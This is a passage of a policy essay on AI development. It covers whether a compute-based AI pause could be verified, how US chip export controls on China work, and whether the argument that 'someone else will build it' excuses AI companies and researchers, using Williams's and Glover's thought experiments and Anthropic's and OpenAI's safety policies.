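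The estimate assumes that a cheating country would start from nothing, but it probably wouldn't. A country that paused would keep its existing models, and a secret team could go on improving the best of them, which takes much less computing than training a new one. MIRI's draft caps this kind of training at a lower level, but inspectors would struggle to enforce that cap against a few thousand hidden chips. A country could also steal the other side's best model just before the pause began.

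Better training methods also weaken any fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed to train a given model halves every eight months, then in four years a legal training run could produce a model that would take 64 times as much computing to train today. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This would be the hardest part to check, because a few people with an idea can start the research. But they would need chips to test the idea, which is one reason to expect slower progress during a pause.

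Sceptics think that a cap on computing power would limit the abilities governments fear only while the two stay closely linked, and a new method, like the one behind OpenAI's o1, could weaken that link at any time. They also doubt that inspectors could distinguish safety research from research on making AI more capable, since both use the same chips and staff. And a country might gain from cheating even if others eventually found out. Unlike the use of a nuclear weapon, which is obvious at once, a secretly built self-improving system might make a country too strong to punish by the time anyone noticed. The sceptics conclude that every government must expect its rivals to cheat, so a pause would mostly hold back the careful countries.

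This conclusion is too strong. It relies on a decisive and lasting advantage, for which there is little evidence so far, and it assumes that the cheat could control what it built. A government also doesn't need to be certain that its rival is complying, and 58% confidence was enough in the worked example in the game theory section. The sceptics' arguments about ability and computing are stronger, and they support Carlsmith's doubt that a verified pause could last for decades.

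### How the chip controls work

If China won't agree to slow down, the United States could try to slow it down anyway. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. The Trump administration later relaxed these rules. In August 2025 it let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they paid the Treasury 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). That December it approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 for a 25% share (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025).

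Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule restricting this. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although most American-owned buyers there are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

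Enforcement is the weak point of chip export controls. American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that officials have no good way to track chips in large numbers, that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and middlemen, and that the rules in Europe and Asia have usually been looser than in the United States.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have probably reduced China's computing capacity a great deal. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the Hudson Institute, which gives the controls much of the credit, thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The controls have had less effect on Chinese models. Critics' favourite example is DeepSeek, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how it nearly matched o1 with a fraction of the computing power. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to many more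 chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates what the controls could still achieve by comparing the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the United States blocks smuggling, rentals and H200 sales to China. The table shows the projected ratio of American to Chinese capacity in 2030 in each scenario.

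| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 17 | 5 |

Scott Alexander's rule of thumb for converting computing power into time implies that stricter controls would lengthen the American lead by about six to thirteen months if Chinese production grows slowly, and by about three to five months if it grows fast. Even the smaller gain would roughly equal most current estimates of the lead in models.

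Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips sooner, and that America should keep China dependent on American ones. Software companies made a version of this argument, known as foreign availability, about encryption in the 1990s. If he is right, Chinese production would grow slowly under looser controls and quickly under stricter ones. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so strict controls would gain nothing.

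But China seems to want its own chips whatever the United States does. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases. Nearly a year later, in November 2026, Bessent said there had been very few orders. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own industry, though some Chinese companies may have preferred the chips they were renting or smuggling. Either way, selling to China has not made it give up on Huawei.

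Huawei is also far from filling the gap, by Somala and Bye's estimate of its output. Unlike encryption software, chips require factories and machines that take years to build, and the controls cover the machines too. The foreign availability argument is therefore weak for the next few years, but it could be strong by 2030.

### Controls and treaties depend on the same facts

People who want chip controls and people who want a verified pause often disagree about China, but both need the following to be true:

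| Fact | If it is false, chip controls fail because | If it is false, a verified slowdown fails because |
|---|---|---|
| Better models need many more chips | China can manage with few | A limit on computing doesn't limit ability |
| Governments can trace chips | Smugglers get round the ban | Secret projects escape notice |
| China can't soon make enough advanced chips | Huawei replaces Nvidia | China can equip hidden sites from its own factories |
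| Governments can see who uses a data centre | Companies rent what they can't buy | Companies train banned models in third countries |

Someone who thinks DeepSeek proved that chips hardly matter has an objection to both export controls and a treaty limiting training. Someone who trusts the controls to hold China back should be less sure that such a treaty is unenforceable. But a treaty has to catch nearly every large project, whereas controls succeed if they slow China by a year, even if many chips get through. The Nvidia chips that have reached China despite the restrictions use over 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power about a million H100s. Inspectors would have to locate those chips before they could verify compliance.

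### Do the controls make an agreement harder?

In one way, the controls should make China more willing to sign. In the earlier example, racing was worth 20 to China because it had a 20% chance of overtaking the United States. If the controls cut that chance to 10%, racing would be worth only 10, and a much smaller threat would persuade China to accept second place.

But the controls also widen the gap that a deal would make permanent, and they give Beijing more reason to suspect containment. After Shenzhen, analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip rule was one of several things that would test the détente. The controls are useful in bargaining only if Washington is willing to give some of them up, and it has never offered to give any up in return for a slowdown. Amodei and others who rely on the controls to make American pacing safe would have good reason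 not to make that offer.

The controls also affect what inspectors could see. If Chinese companies trained their models on American-owned cloud computers, as in Rhodium's looser scenario, the United States could monitor much of their training and cut them off if they broke an agreement. The new rule makes this arrangement harder and gives them more reason to use Huawei chips in Chinese data centers, where Americans could see very little without a treaty. Looser controls would shrink the American advantage in computing, but they might make a verified slowdown easier to reach. If no agreement came, the United States would have given up part of its lead without getting a slowdown in return.

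## Does "someone else will build it" excuse a company or a researcher?

Even if the United States is right not to slow down alone, it doesn't follow that any particular company is right to build powerful AI, or that a researcher is right to help. Companies and researchers often say that if they refused, somebody else would do the work. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek gave this reason for carrying on, and philosophers debated the same argument about weapons research in the 1970s.

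### George and the keener chemist

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find a job. His health is poor, and he and his wife have small children to support. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will exist whether or not George joins it, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

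Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, should tell George to accept, because his family gains and the research goes a little more slowly. Williams objected that they must also find this answer obvious, when many people would doubt that it is right. He held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, rather than other people's. He thought George would lose his integrity if he had to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans made that the efficient choice.

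Williams accepted that a person may sometimes do something terrible to prevent something worse. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a traveller called Jim can save nineteen by shooting one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. A researcher who could prevent a catastrophe by staying in a job would therefore have an answer to Williams. But Jim can see the captives and has a fairly good idea of what the soldiers will do, while the researcher has to guess whether staying would prevent a catastrophe.

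Jonathan Glover was readier than Williams to judge acts by their results. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody. But each has still taken a whole lunch's worth of beans, and the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that we should count a tiny share of a harm, even when nobody could perceive it.

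Dividing a company's expected harm among its employees is a good reply to an employee who says that one person's work is too small to matter. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per employee if divided equally. The same accounting would give each employee a share of any lives the company's AI saves.

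George's excuse is different, because he would be replaced. If another bandit is waiting to take each bean, the villagers go hungry whatever any one bandit does. Glover also considered side effects, such as the influence that one person's refusal has on other people. So the excuse mixes up three questions:

1. **Outcome:** would the result be different if this person or company refused?
2. **Responsibility:** if not, does the person or company still share the blame for it?
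3. **Example:** would refusing, or taking part, change what others do?

Even if someone else would build the same system, a company or researcher may still be responsible for building it. A hired killer is guilty even if the client would otherwise have hired someone else. And someone whose own work makes no difference may still influence others by refusing to do it.

### The "calculated bet"

Anthropic has given the best-known company version of the excuse. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes the company calling its work a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others who care less about safety.

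Anthropic's argument is mainly about outcomes. Like George's colleague, Anthropic argues that the technology will come anyway and that the result will be better if the more scrupulous party takes part. That is true only if powerful AI is coming at about the same time with or without Anthropic, Anthropic is more careful than the developers it displaces, and it stays that way under competition.

George's colleague wanted him in the laboratory because he would be slow, so the plan would have failed if George had turned out to be its most productive chemist. Anthropic now has some of the strongest models in the world, so it resembles George less than it did when it was small. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, says the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at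 all. By Zarkesh's account, it later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese companies better models to distil, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic could answer that a company can be careful without being slow, and that only a company at the frontier can study the most dangerous models. But the word "regardless" leaves out Anthropic's own effect on the speed of the field. The more Anthropic contributes to that speed, the less it can treat it as outside its control.

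### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The excuse also appears in the policies companies write to limit their own risks. The "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

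This reasoning is fairly good for some kinds of misuse. A terrorist seeking help with a weapon will use whichever model provides it, so once one unguarded model is available, a second adds less danger. The reasoning is much worse for loss of control, where each careless developer adds a separate chance of disaster. If five developers each run an independent 2% risk, the total is about 9.6%, yet each can say, like Glover's bandits, that its own share is small compared with everyone else's. Even with misuse, two companies with unguarded models could each say that fixing its own would achieve nothing while the other's was available.

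OpenAI may drop or rewrite the clause. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped the promise in its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training a model that passed certain thresholds unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

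Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its promises also depend on what competitors do. The strictest of these apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress.

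| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
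| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic changed the policy to prepare for the situation in the last row, which it says has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to plan for. So its firm promises cover the cases in which it would give up least by keeping them, and in the hardest case the public has to rely on the company's judgement.

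There is a good argument for promises like these. In a stag hunt, each side will hold back if the others do, and saying so in advance helps them trust one another. But the second promise applies only once Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor, and companies keep most of that evidence secret.

The old promise may never have been as firm as it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee, writing personally, says the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not match them. The employee adds that Anthropic is to blame for people thinking otherwise. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This affects whether a company can lead by example, because competitors and recruits have less reason to respond to a promise if they expect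 it to lapse when keeping it would hurt the company.

### Should researchers leave?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, quotes his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly." If he is right, Anthropic's calculated bet fails, because the company isn't careful enough for its place at the frontier to do much good.

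*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several people who stayed agreed with him in public. One of them, the alignment lead Evan Hubinger, also said that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). People can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether leaving would reduce it.

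Anthropic presumably gave Coxon's work to someone else, so his departure may not have slowed its model development much. His example had a larger effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after his post, which company heads then increased by calling for a slowdown. Amodei published his own call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, though he gave other reasons for it. Later resignations will probably attract less notice.

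In October, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He rejected the claims that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that each American company must get there before the others, because he thought no country or company was ready to build it safely. He granted that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thought their safety work was not doing enough to slow the race.

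Bengio's appeal weakens the excuse because it addresses many people at once, and a company that can easily replace one researcher could not replace a third of its researchers in a month. The danger is that only the most cautious would listen, leaving the companies with the people who worry least, as George's colleague feared. That danger is a better reason to stay for safety researchers than for people like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable.

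Some researchers are also harder to replace than people who make this excuse assume. Karpf writes that competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. They would be unlikely to pay that much if the next candidate were nearly as good.

Researchers have choices besides staying and giving up. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton went to METR, which evaluates AI companies from outside. Williams's example would have been much easier if George had been offered a job inspecting weapons laboratories.

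### Who profits from the conclusion?

People who say someone else would build AI anyway are often paid to build it. Frazier notes that Amodei has "significant skin in the game" because Anthropic's value is soaring. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but also that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

A selfish motive doesn't make an argument false, and George's need for a salary is no evidence of how zealous the other chemist is. But a selfish motive is a reason to trust the speaker's word less. The calculated bet depends on the claims that Anthropic is unusually careful and that its competitors are not, and outsiders can't easily check either one.

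Zarkesh explains how honest people could get such claims wrong. If Anthropic pushes the frontier because it distrusts its competitors, thinking better of them makes its work harder to justify. Zarkesh did not see how much this had affected his thinking until he left. Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Zarkesh, though a critic, gives the company a lot of credit for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next model and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, all of which cost money. The critics have interests too. Bengio's letter invites people to join the cause his non-profit, LawZero, pursues, and Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work.

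### Do other companies follow?

Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic could influence other companies by example. In his November essay, he says its founders hoped to make AI less dangerous overall than it would have been without the company, and expected competitors to adopt its safety methods and match its practices. He thinks the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but that others have some. If so, Anthropic could have had some of this influence while staying further behind, without speeding up the field as much.

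Some evidence supports his view. In a post announcing the February policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. The company admits that its capability thresholds did not produce the agreement about risks it had hoped for, partly because the tests gave ambiguous results.

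But the timing does not prove that one company's policy caused another's. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. In between, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies for an AI summit. A more recent case has the same weakness. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting work with METR and three other outside groups, two months after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. By then OpenAI had suffered the Hugging Face break-in, and the White House accord had recommended similar steps.

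Interviews with staff at the other companies, or their internal messages, would be better evidence because they could show whether managers adopted a practice because recruits had mentioned it. Researchers could also compare practices that Anthropic adopted early with similar ones it did not, and see which spread faster. Practices that are easy to adopt are a weak test, since a company might copy them for publicity. Anthropic's delay of its next model and its 14-day wait are stronger tests. If OpenAI or Google adopted something as difficult before any law required it, that would support Amodei's claim, and if neither did, the claim would look doubtful for the measures that matter most.

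A company can also encourage its rivals to cooperate. In November OpenAI published its record of pre-training loss, which measures how well its models predict text. Companies usually guard this information closely. Zarkesh calls the publication a "true olive branch", but adds that OpenAI may favour limits based on pre-training loss for competitive reasons.

Even proof that competitors copy Anthropic would not show that its existence makes the world safer. Suppose the other companies would run a combined 10% risk of disaster without Anthropic, and its example cuts this to 9%. If Anthropic's own models add half a percentage point, the world is safer only if the extra competition Anthropic creates adds less than another half point. Estimating the effect of that competition would require knowing how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic, which is much harder to find out than who copied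 whom.
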